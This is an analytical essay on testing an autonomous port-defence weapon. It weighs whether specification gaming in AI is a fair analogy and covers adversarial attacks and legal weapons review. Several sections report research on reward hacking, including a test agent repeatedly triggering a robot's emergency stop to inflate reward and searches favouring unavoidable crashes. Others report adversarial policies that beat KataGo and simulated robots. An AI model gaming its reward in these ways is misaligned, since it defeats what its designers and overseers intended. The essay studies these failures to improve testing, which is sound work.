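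For ACAS X, a failure meant two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found such a failure in 18. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react, so the pilot who had been told to climb did so from below the other aircraft. They couldn't tell whether the other 82 encounters had no possible failure or the search had missed it.

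Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound, since no other failure is more likely. But the bound applies to each path separately, and many unlikely paths can add up to a considerable risk. It also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the method can get stuck on a local one. Finally, the bound covers only failures in E, so it doesn't limit how likely the weapon is to fire on an unmarked fishing boat.

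### The worker who kept stopping the robot

The clearest case of a test search gaming its reward comes from simulated tests of a car factory's delivery robot. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, modeled the robot and a human worker. The robot's controller predicted where the worker would go, and in most settings a laser scanner triggered an emergency stop if anything came too close. A learning agent controlled the worker's speed and direction and searched for movements that led to a collision.

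Its reward came from a risk score that Huck and colleagues calculated at every time step. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds. If the robot was moving but not touching the worker, the score was e^(−distance), which is always below 1 and grows as the two get closer. Otherwise the score was 0. One version of the agent received the score at every step, so its rewards accumulated. Another received only the highest score reached, at the end of the sequence.

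Huck and colleagues compared both versions against random movements, using three starting positions and three scanner settings. They ran each of the 27 resulting configurations three times. Each of the 81 runs had up to 20,000 action sequences of at most 30 simulated seconds each.

The agent with accumulated rewards often found a behavior that earned more reward than a collision. It walked the worker in front of the robot, which made an emergency stop, and then moved the worker out of the scanner's range so that the robot would start again. It repeated this until time ran out.

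This could increase the agent's total reward. The agent gets no reward while the robot is stationary, so it has to let the robot restart. Each step the worker spends half a metre from a moving robot adds about 0.61. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, 165 such steps add as much as the mildest collision, which would also end the sequence.

Huck and colleagues first tried ending any sequence in which the worker stayed in the scanner's range for long without a collision. This reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. They then rewarded only the highest risk in a sequence, which eliminated the behaviour as far as they could find. Under this rule, a hundred emergency stops earn no more than a single stop, and any collision earns at least 100 times as much as the closest near miss. The average running time over the nine combinations of start and scanner fell from about 57 hours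 to 34, with savings ranging from 19 to 61 per cent.

The agent rewarded for the highest risk found more collisions than random movements in 24 of 27 configurations, and the agent with accumulated rewards did so in 19. (The 27 configurations include the random method, so the comparison probably covers nine settings with three runs each.) Even the search that gamed its reward usually did better than random movements, though it wasted much of its time. One collision that an agent found revealed a real flaw, a gap in the laser scanner's coverage.

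Neither agent found many more kinds of collision than random movements did. The study covers only one robot, and Huck and colleagues don't claim that their findings hold generally.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A search can also earn its full reward and still be of little use. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of simulated self-driving cars at a pedestrian crossing. The agent controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the cars' sensors. With the ordinary reward, it returned 25 failures, all of one type, in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it. The formula counted every one as a failure of the car, but engineers could not use them to improve its driving.

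Corso and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to count a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and braking for more than a chosen share of the run. In a simpler scenario with one car and one pedestrian, the search with the ordinary reward mostly found collisions in which the car had done nothing wrong. With the new definition, the car had behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time in most of the collisions it found. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead, a weakness an engineer can fix.

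The other remedy kept the same definition of failure but gave the agent extra reward for failures that differed from those it had already found. With the same search effort, the 25 failures included four in which a car drove too close to a pedestrian and six in which one car got too close to another. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming that exploits a flawed score from gaming that exploits gaps in the environment. Both of these studies are mainly about flawed scores. Huck and colleagues had excluded collisions in which the worker walks into a stationary robot, which is the loophole that Corso's agent used, but their own agent found a different loophole.

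Current work still has this problem. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Xiao, Yan and colleagues replayed simulated crashes with a model of a careful, competent driver in place of the self-driving system, leaving the movements of the car that caused the conflict unchanged. A crash is evidence about the system only if the careful driver would have avoided it. The careful driver avoided 7.3, 21.1 and 44.8 per cent of the crashes produced by three collision-seeking methods. For Xiao and colleagues' own method, the figure was 88.7 per cent in city traffic but 57.5 per cent at roundabouts. The result also depends on how the careful driver is modelled. In city traffic, two other driver models gave 79.7 and 97.1 per cent.

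*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains why searches tend towards such crashes. As test cases get harder, fewer ways of driving remain safe, and eventually none do. If a search is rewarded only for crashes, nothing makes it stop before that point. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler check, which counts a collision as avoidable if the car at any moment had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop. The paper treats a high share of avoidable collisions as only weak evidence that the tests are useful.

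### A low failure count may come from a weak search

Pointless crashes are easy to recognise. A search that finds few failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the agent may be bad at finding them.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that steered two vessels towards a third, whose collision-avoidance system had the known weakness that it could respond to only one vessel at a time. The agent caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. After Sitorus and colleagues changed the system to turn to port instead of starboard, the same agent caused a collision in only 19.

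The new version still responded to one vessel at a time, although the counts alone made the change appear to have prevented nearly three quarters of the collisions. After Sitorus and colleagues retrained the agent on both versions, the agent caused collisions in 55 per cent of cases with either one. The system that turned to port was the same before and after the retraining, so the rise from 19 to 55 per cent came entirely from a better search.

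A search trained against last year's weapon may therefore make a navy's current weapon look safer than it is. Retraining the search is straightforward but takes a lot of computing time (each of the main training runs took around five days on 64 processor cores). A search that repeats itself also has a straightforward remedy. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first searched for conflicts between vehicles and then altered these until they became collisions. It found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods.

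### More searching does not find the fishing boat

An agent that tests the port weapon would probably learn something like Corso's pedestrian trick. It could steer a ferry to within 1.9 km of an attack boat just before the weapon fires. Every such run breaks the 2 km rule, even if the shot was justified.

This wastes computer time and may crowd out more useful failures, but people can see what happened. The simulator reproduces the run exactly when given the same disturbances, so an officer can watch the replay and dismiss the run within minutes. The testers can then change the reward, for example by rewarding only shots that a careful commander would have withheld.

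In the fishing boat example, by contrast, about 200 of 20,000 random encounters would be uncounted cases, and the formula would miss every wrong engagement in them.

A guided search may do even worse, because its reward penalizes including the boats. Suppose the simulator adds an unmarked fishing boat to an encounter with a probability of 0.01, and the agent can choose whether it appears. Including the boat lowers the agent's reward by 4.6, the size of the natural logarithm of 0.01, while leaving it out barely changes the reward. If the weapon then fires 0.3 km from the boat, the agent's reward doesn't increase, since the robustness score doesn't depend on unmarked vessels. A well-trained agent would therefore tend to produce fewer uncounted cases than the 200 expected by chance.

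The one exception is when the weapon fires at a fishing boat that happens to be within 2 km of a marked ship. The formula then records a failure, but for the wrong reason. Someone who watches the replay may notice what the weapon was aiming at, if the simulator shows it.

A smarter search doesn't help either if its score comes from the same formula. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a language model that looks for failures by lowering the robustness score. For six specifications in a standard set of benchmarks, it typically found a failure in its first simulation, which is practically impossible for a purely numerical search. Such a model can surely recognize a fishing boat, but finding one doesn't lower a robustness score based on transponders.

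Human judgement can guide the search directly. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label moments in simulated motorway traffic as dangerous or not, trained a classifier on the labels and rewarded the search agent for reaching dangerous moments. In one scenario, the median share of time during which the tested car behaved improperly rose from 21 to 32 per cent. Naval officers could label port encounters in the same way, and might well mark the fishing boat as a danger. But the classifier would need the boat's position as an input, and in their design the labels only guide the search, so the old formula would still determine what counts as a failure.

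The reliable way to find the problem is for someone to look for it deliberately. If officers watched random recordings and recognised every wrong engagement, they would need to watch about 1,500 recordings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong engagement that the formula misses. If someone who knows the harbour told them to watch only encounters with unmarked boats, 14 recordings would give them the same chance. Once the testers add those boats to the formula, a shot 0.3 km from one scores −1.7 km, which directs the search towards more such shots.

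### Whether this rescues the analogy

A defender of the analogy could reply that the reinforcement learning agent used in the weapon test supplies what the argument lacked, something that exploits the formula. This is right for the tester's agent. Its reward can be misspecified in the usual sense, and the usual remedies apply: rewarding the worst moment instead of the total, defining failures more carefully, and checking what the agent did.

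A test search can exploit errors in the formula without the weapon doing so. The search is rewarded for causing recorded failures, so it tends toward cases where the formula overcounts them, such as the ferry at 1.9 km. A learner rewarded for avoiding recorded failures would instead tend toward cases where the formula undercounts them, such as the fishing boat. Evidence that test searches exploit overcounting is therefore poor evidence that weapons exploit undercounting. A fixed-logic weapon still has an *r* of 0.2, however the search behaves.

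The search can still do harm by misleading the people who read its results. A navy will understandably have more confidence in a weapon that survived 20,000 attempts to make it fail than in one that survived 20,000 random encounters. That confidence may be justified for ferries and cargo ships, but for fishing boats the random encounters are probably better evidence, because they would have included about 200 uncounted cases that the search's objective discouraged it from testing.

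## An enemy chooses the conditions in which the weapon operates

In the standard account of specification gaming, the agent finds the flaw through its own optimisation, and nobody arranges the environment to expose it. The StarCraft agents, for example, reached the regenerating shields without being led there. Dharna and colleagues attribute both such gaming and new strategies in Go to an algorithm that rewards whatever earns high returns.

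The enemy, rather than the port weapon itself, looks for flaws. An enemy who wants to get boats past the weapon, or to make it kill fishermen, will watch how it behaves, try things and repeat what works.

### From 2 wrong engagements to 100

The figure of 2 unrecorded wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters assumes ordinary traffic, in which 1 encounter in 100 is an uncounted case. Suppose the enemy starts hiding its attack boats among fishing boats without transponders, so that *s* rises from 0.01 to 0.5. With *r* still at 0.2 and nobody stopping the shots, the result is

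1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 100

The weapon now makes fifty times as many wrong engagements, although neither it nor the formula has changed. The number of recorded failures probably falls. If they all come from encounters other than uncounted cases, halving the number of those encounters roughly halves the recorded failures. The table applies this to both versions of the weapon. Version B is the one that scored better and relied heavily on transponders.

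| Per 1,000 encounters | A, *s* = 0.01 | B, *s* = 0.01 | A, *s* = 0.5 | B, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that the formula records | 4 | 3 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| Wrong engagements that it misses | 2 | 5 | 100 | 250 |
| All wrong engagements | 6 | 8 | about 102 | about 252 |

Choosing B over A causes 2 extra wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, but about 150 against this enemy. A small mistake in procurement can therefore become a large one after the sale, while both weapons would appear to improve under the formula.

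The arithmetic is an instance of a general difference between average and worst performance. Let *q*(*e*) be the share of encounters that are of kind *e*, and let *w*(*e*) be the rate of wrong engagements in that kind. The shares together are the operating distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Then

average rate = Σ *q*(*e*) × *w*(*e*)

worst rate = the largest value of Σ *q*(*e*) × *w*(*e*) over every *q* in *Q*

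where *Q* is the set of operating distributions that the enemy can bring about. If the enemy can raise *s* to 0.5 and no further, the worst rate of unrecorded wrong engagements is 100 per 1,000. If it can turn every encounter into an uncounted case, the worst rate is 200.

Random test runs estimate the average well, and more runs improve the estimate. But they don't reveal *Q*, which depends on how many boats the enemy has, how well it knows the harbour and what it is willing to do.

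Even 200 wrong engagements per 1,000 may be too low an estimate, because *r* is an average. Suppose the weapon goes wrong in 15 per cent of uncounted cases by day and 65 per cent by night, and one such case in ten happens at night. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.2. But if an enemy attacks only at night, *r* is 0.65, and at *s* = 0.5 the weapon makes 325 wrong engagements per 1,000.

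Testers can reduce this problem with little extra work by reporting the error rate separately for each kind of encounter. A figure such as "wrong in 65 per cent of night encounters with unmarked boats" stays accurate even when the enemy changes the mix of traffic and so invalidates an overall rate of "2 per 1,000".

The enemy's control over these conditions is limited too. The fishermen may refuse to go out with attack boats among them, and the navy can close the channel to fishing or switch the weapon off once bodies turn up. How quickly the navy responds matters a lot. If it withdraws the weapon after 50 encounters at *s* = 0.5, the weapon will already have made 5 wrong engagements on average, more than the formula would have missed in 2,000 ordinary encounters.

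### The likeliest failure may be the wrong one to look for

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by the probability of their disturbances, which is reasonable for wind and sensor noise but not for boats that an enemy steers. If the simulator adds each unmarked boat independently with a probability of 0.01, the probability of three crossing together is one in a million. The search will rank a failure caused by that crossing below almost any other, even though an enemy with three boats can arrange it every night.

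The upper bound from such a search has the same weakness, because an enemy's choices aren't random draws. A better model would keep the probabilities for the weather but let an opponent choose the boats, within the boats' physical limits and the enemy's budget. The testers would then have to state what they believe about the enemy, which is harder than measuring the weather.

The enemy can learn that the weapon misjudges unmarked boats without knowing the formula, the 2 km rule or the transponder criterion. Keeping the failure specification secret therefore gives little protection, although it may stop a maker from designing the weapon to fit it.

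An enemy can exploit rules that protect civilians in two ways. It can try to provoke a strike on civilians, which may hurt the navy politically more than losing a patrol boat would. Or it can stay close to people the weapon must spare and count on it not to fire. Making Version A stricter leaves it more exposed to the second tactic, and making it looser leaves it more exposed to the first. Without an enemy, the engineers could settle on a compromise that suited the harbour's usual traffic, but an enemy can study that compromise and choose the tactic it guards against less well.

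Testing the separate requirement to stop attackers would reveal that the weapon holds fire too readily, but only if the testers simulated attackers who stay close to civilians.

### Opponents who beat a trained player without playing well

The cleanest evidence comes from games, where researchers can freeze one player and train another to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated two-legged and four-legged robots. The frozen players, called victims, had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as long, and could see what the victim did but not its inner workings.

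In one game a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games. Hiding the normal blocker's position made the runner do worse.

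The blockers' strange behaviour alone didn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time. Testing the runner against thousands of random opponents would therefore have suggested that it could cope with odd behaviour. It could on average, but not in the worst case, when someone had selected the behaviour for its effect on the runner.

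The attack didn't work everywhere. In a sumo match between two-legged robots, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims. It also did poorly in matches between four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for the victim to observe. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first, but it had to change its method and trip the runner.

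Go is a harder test because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. Their first adversary played a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and got it to end the game early when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

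Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The second adversary still lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in over 97 per cent of games at a superhuman setting, and in 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions for each move.

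KataGo's developers and Wang's colleagues tried to fix this in several ways. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested these fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Result against the attack it was built for | Result against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against ending the game early | Attacker won 0 of 1,000 games | Attacker won 96 per cent |
| Extra training on ring positions | Attacker won no games | Attacker won up to 92 per cent |
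| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attackers won a few per cent | Attacker won 81 per cent |

The win rates come from different search settings, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, which lost to rings too. People found the different rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

The defences helped somewhat. Attackers had to train more for each win, and they won less often when KataGo searched further. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, the last attacker won 42 per cent of games at a high search setting. But the newly trained attack in the last row used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defence.

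This may carry over only partly to a port, because an enemy rarely has a copy of the weapon to practise against for millions of runs. Practice mattered for Wang's adversary, which won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other Go programs without further training. But one of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without help from a computer. Other people used it against several more programs. A machine may be needed to find a weakness like this, but once someone understands it, they can teach it to others.

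KataGo lost these games even though nothing was badly wrong with the reward formula. Players are supposed to win at Go, and KataGo's training rewarded winning. So an enemy can exploit a system whose designers specified everything correctly, and a navy that perfected its failure specification would still be vulnerable.

### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine suggests that an enemy can defeat weapons with fixed logic as well as learned systems such as KataGo. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023. The share fell below 10 per cent within several months, and Ukraine stopped using the shell. The assessments attributed the decline to Russian jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal.

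Ukrainian observers had judged the hits by eye. They also warned that gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period and that nobody saw where many of them landed, so the true rate is uncertain. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reported a steeper decline to Congress, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent within six weeks. Patt put the peak of a new weapon's effectiveness at about two weeks, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The two accounts disagree about the starting point and speed of the decline, but both undercut the shell's reputation for hitting a target with a single shot.

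The results were more mixed for JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary aircraft bombs into guided ones. It arrived in February 2023 and surprised the Russians, but within weeks bombs were missing by between 65 feet and about three quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered a more jam-resistant version in May, Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its low in July. It was still above 60 per cent for much of the year. Leaked American documents, discussed in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, also suggested that jamming affected these bombs.

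Nearly 90 per cent of the small GBU-39 bombs still hit their targets, though Ukraine had received the first of them only in November 2023 and the assessments end in April 2024. Ukrainian officials expected whatever was working then to become much less effective within a year. Ukraine's command also asked for M26 rockets, an old unguided type that scatters small bombs over a wide area. Jamming doesn't affect the M26, but it is much less precise than a guided rocket with a clear satellite signal, so comparing the two on a test range without jamming would have given no reason to ask for it.

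All of this is good evidence that an enemy can ruin a weapon's performance by changing only the conditions around it. It is weaker evidence about formulas, because jamming makes a shell miss the point that people chose, whereas the port weapon chooses the wrong point. A senior American official also told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some of these munitions. Jamming may not explain all of the failures, since some guided shells that don't use GPS also became less effective, and nobody seems to know why.

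Russia has since had to protect its own weapons from Ukrainian jamming, too. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed attack drone. *Researchers* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported that the accuracy of Russian guided bombs improved markedly during 2026, despite the jamming. A hit rate measured in this war depends on the jamming and countermeasures in use at the time, so its date matters nearly as much as its value.

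Jamming is also a reason to make weapons more autonomous. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russian drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This leaves jammers less to disrupt. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that jamming over Kyiv stops drones that depend on GPS or radio but not autonomous ones.

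*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, describes a tradeoff in using AI on drones. The most capable models need outside computers, so the drone depends on a link that the enemy can jam or exploit. Models small enough to run on the drone work without the link but can do less. GovAI considers AI models still brittle in unpredictable and contested environments, and wants the Pentagon to develop evaluations under harsh real-world conditions.

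If militaries use autonomous weapons where interference is worst, those weapons will often operate in conditions that an enemy has deliberately made difficult. These are the conditions that a test range is least likely to reproduce.

### Testing against an enemy who isn't there

The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing of autonomous systems. It advises testers to use simulated enemy forces and AI to probe for weaknesses, vary the kinds of attack, repeat the exercise as they learn more about the system, and test each layer of its defences. It also advises them to estimate how a successful attack would affect the mission, which matters because an enemy will prefer the most damaging weakness to the easiest one to find.

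According to the guidebook, the main limitation is that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. Testers often can't get the enemy's newest equipment, and they can't test against tactics the enemy hasn't invented yet. Before the war in Ukraine, these Western munitions had never faced an opponent that could jam GPS as well as Russia. A simulated enemy at the port will do what its programmers thought of. If they thought only of fast boats approaching from the open sea, the weapon could pass every adversarial test and still fail on the first night that the boats came out with the fishing fleet.

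The guidebook therefore calls for testing to continue after the navy accepts the weapon. Red teams, whose job is to play the enemy, would try to make the fielded system fail, while others monitored its performance. One reason it gives is that many failures with grave consequences are very rare. They are rare in a harbour at peace, but an enemy who has found such a failure can choose how often it happens.

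This advice conflicts with a sensible safety practice. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a learned model and then freeze it, so that later training can't introduce new faults. Freezing also lets the enemy practise against a model that doesn't change. Frequent updates would make that practice less useful, but each update would need testing, and a navy in a hurry might skip some of it. JDAM's makers took about three months to deliver their improved version, and the Russians drove the hit rate down again in less time than that.

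A red team also needs the right measure of success. If the exercise counts only violations of the 2 km rule, the team has no reason to send fishing boats. The navy would learn more by asking the team to make the weapon do something that would embarrass the navy, and having officers judge afterwards whether the team succeeded.

### What "adversarial Goodhart" covers

AI researchers have a term that seems to fit the port. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. They distinguish four causes:

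- Regressional: choosing a high score also chooses lucky errors, as when a navy picks the best of a hundred designs.
- Extremal: the search reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes and thereby breaks the link.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals breaks it.

The port looks like a textbook example of the adversarial kind. Recorded failures fall from 4 to 2 while wrong engagements rise from 6 to 102, so the count no longer says anything useful about safety. But the detailed version of the idea assumes more than that. In it, the other party acts knowing that a regulator will later select by the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model:

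*M_R* = *G_R* + *X* and *M_A* = *G_A* × *X*

Here *G_R* is the regulator's goal, *M_R* is its metric, and *X* is the error between them. *G_A* is the other party's goal, and *M_A* is what that party selects for. If *X* is as often negative as positive, a high *M_A* is no evidence of a high or low *G_A*. Once the regulator keeps only the cases with a high *M_R*, most of the remaining errors are positive and a high *M_A* goes with a high *G_A*, which helps the other party.

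This model describes a hostile supplier well, because such a supplier could know the acceptance test and offer the navy designs whose hidden weaknesses were correlated with good scores. It doesn't describe the enemy in the boats, who arrives after the navy has chosen a design and may never have heard of the test. The looser definition, somebody with different goals, still covers that enemy.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how agents can stumble into one another's optimisation failures or exploit them on purpose. The enemy at the port exploits the weapon on purpose but stumbles into the gap in the formula.

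Gao and colleagues use "adversarial Goodhart" differently, to mean that a trained policy manipulates its own proxy. They didn't expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because their language models were too weak. So even if weapons and AI systems both suffer from adversarial Goodhart effects, that doesn't show that the analogy holds, because the adversary is the enemy in the case of weapons and the system itself in the case of AI.

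### Ordinary AI systems have attackers too

One could object that the presence of an enemy doesn't separate weapons from AI, because deployed AI has enemies too. People try to trick chatbots, fool image classifiers and mislead trading programs. Tseng and colleagues list image classifiers and large language models among the systems that fail badly under attack, and Wang and colleagues worry about self-driving cars and automated trading.

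That is correct, and it means the useful distinction is between failures an outsider provokes and failures caused by a faulty formula, rather than between weapons and AI. A chatbot under attack has more in common with the port weapon than with the StarCraft agents. In both cases an outsider searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour, and the designers' formula may be sound. Research on attacks against AI is therefore a better guide for weapon testers than research on misspecified rewards.

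The two cases still differ in degree. Most people who use a chatbot want it to work, so its average performance is a useful guide to most of its use. A weapon is built for use against an opponent. The port's average of 2 per 1,000 might be accurate in quiet months, but the navy bought the weapon for the months when an enemy is active.

### Whether the enemy takes the optimiser's place

The more serious objection concerns the third step of the original argument, that something exploits the omission. A fixed-logic weapon doesn't exploit it, but the enemy does, and perhaps it doesn't matter which of them does the optimising, since the fishermen die either way.

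The enemy exploits the weapon's behaviour, whereas the agents in StarCraft exploited the reward formula itself. If the testers add unmarked boats to the failure specification but nobody changes the weapon, the enemy still gets its 100 wrong engagements per 1,000. If the engineers instead teach the weapon to recognise fishing boats and leave the specification's formula as it was, the enemy gets almost none.

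The objection is partly right, though. Testers tend to remove the weaknesses that their formula can detect, so the ones that remain are disproportionately those it can't. Suppose a weapon starts with ten weaknesses, of which the formula detects eight, and the developers fix seven of those eight. Three are left, and the formula misses two of them. An enemy who knows nothing about the formula and finds one of the original ten weaknesses at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding one that the formula misses. After the repairs, the chance rises to 67 per cent.

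So a navy has good reason to worry about what its failure specification omits. But the remedies for a misspecified reward change what the learner optimizes for, and adding a penalty term won't change what the enemy wants. The navy instead has to repair the weapon, restrict where and when it operates, or notice quickly when the traffic changes.

Training also ends before anyone fields the system, so testers can examine whatever behaviour it produced, including any gaming. But the enemy starts its search when the weapon enters service and continues for as long as the weapon is in use. Excalibur suggests that a test report can be accurate when the navy accepts the weapon and badly out of date a few months later.

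## What legal review adds to the formula

The gaps in the port's failure specification would matter less if somebody caught them before the navy used the weapon. Defenders of military testing usually argue that the formula only has to sort thousands of runs, because lawyers and senior officials also judge the weapon. These reviewers can consider who is a civilian, not just who has a transponder. While the StarCraft agents trained, the score shaped their behaviour without any such review.

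American policy defines failure more broadly than the port formula. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. These include collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. A shot that kills a fishing crew by mistake is an unintended engagement whether or not the boat was broadcasting. Under the directive, reducing failures doesn't mean never engaging targets, so never firing doesn't count in a weapon's favor.

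The defence works only if the people who apply this broad definition can see what the narrow formula misses and have enough independence and time to reject a weapon. The navy must also use the same weapon they approved.

### What a legal reviewer has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The article doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own directives.

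A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether anyone can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A rifle passes easily, and the reviewer can leave the choice of targets to the soldier. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that choice, so the reviewer also has to consider whether the weapon can operate lawfully in the waters where the navy wants to use it.

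A legal review might find a weapon lawful on the open sea but unlawful in a harbour full of small boats. Reviewers don't have to foresee every misuse, but they do have to judge the expected use, which includes predictable conditions such as a fishing fleet that goes out every night.

### Two shots at the same distance

Two rules of the law of war matter most at the port. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

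Suppose the weapon fires at two attack boats on different nights. Each time, a fishing boat is 0.3 km from the aim point and its crew faces the same risk. The first attack boat is about to ram a crowded ferry, while the second has turned round and is heading out to sea. A commander might lawfully order the first shot and not the second. Both shots would get the same result under any limit on distance, so replacing 2 km with a better number can't fix the formula.

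Engineers could add more variables. Let *h* be the expected civilian harm and *a* the military advantage, and count a shot as a failure if

*h* > *k* × *a*

This can separate the two shots, but somebody has to set *a*, which depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that night, and *k*, for which the law's only guidance is the word "excessive". The formula then applies a judgement that a person made earlier, perhaps about a different situation. That may be good enough for sorting test runs, but somebody still has to make the judgement.

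Distinction has a similar problem. A fishing boat that is laying mines can be a lawful target even when an identical boat beside it is not. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but a rule such as "fire only at 90 per cent confidence" is only as reliable as the confidence estimates. Version B treats a missing signal as strong evidence of an attack, so it could pass that threshold for a harmless fishing boat.

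Lawyers don't always apply these rules well either, and two competent ones might disagree about the second shot. But lawyers can consider facts that nobody thought to include in the formula.

### Who approves an American weapon

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
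| Legal review | Preliminary review | Further review |
| Protection of civilians | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Training and procedures let operators follow the law of war |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirement that the armed services conduct a legal review whenever they buy or modify such a weapon.

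A section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each of these waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same section added provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law about approving and deploying these weapons, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

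The port weapon might not need senior approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. A weapon that fires on fast attack boats could well qualify, though lawyers might argue about whether a crewed boat is materiel. The service would have to document why the exemption applies. The legal review would still be required, and it might be the only check in the directive that directly addresses the law of war before the weapon enters service.

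### A directive under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the process. Congress might see a revised text first, because the law requires the Pentagon to report any change to the defence committees within 30 days. The public may learn less about how officials apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about the specific weapons it has reviewed.

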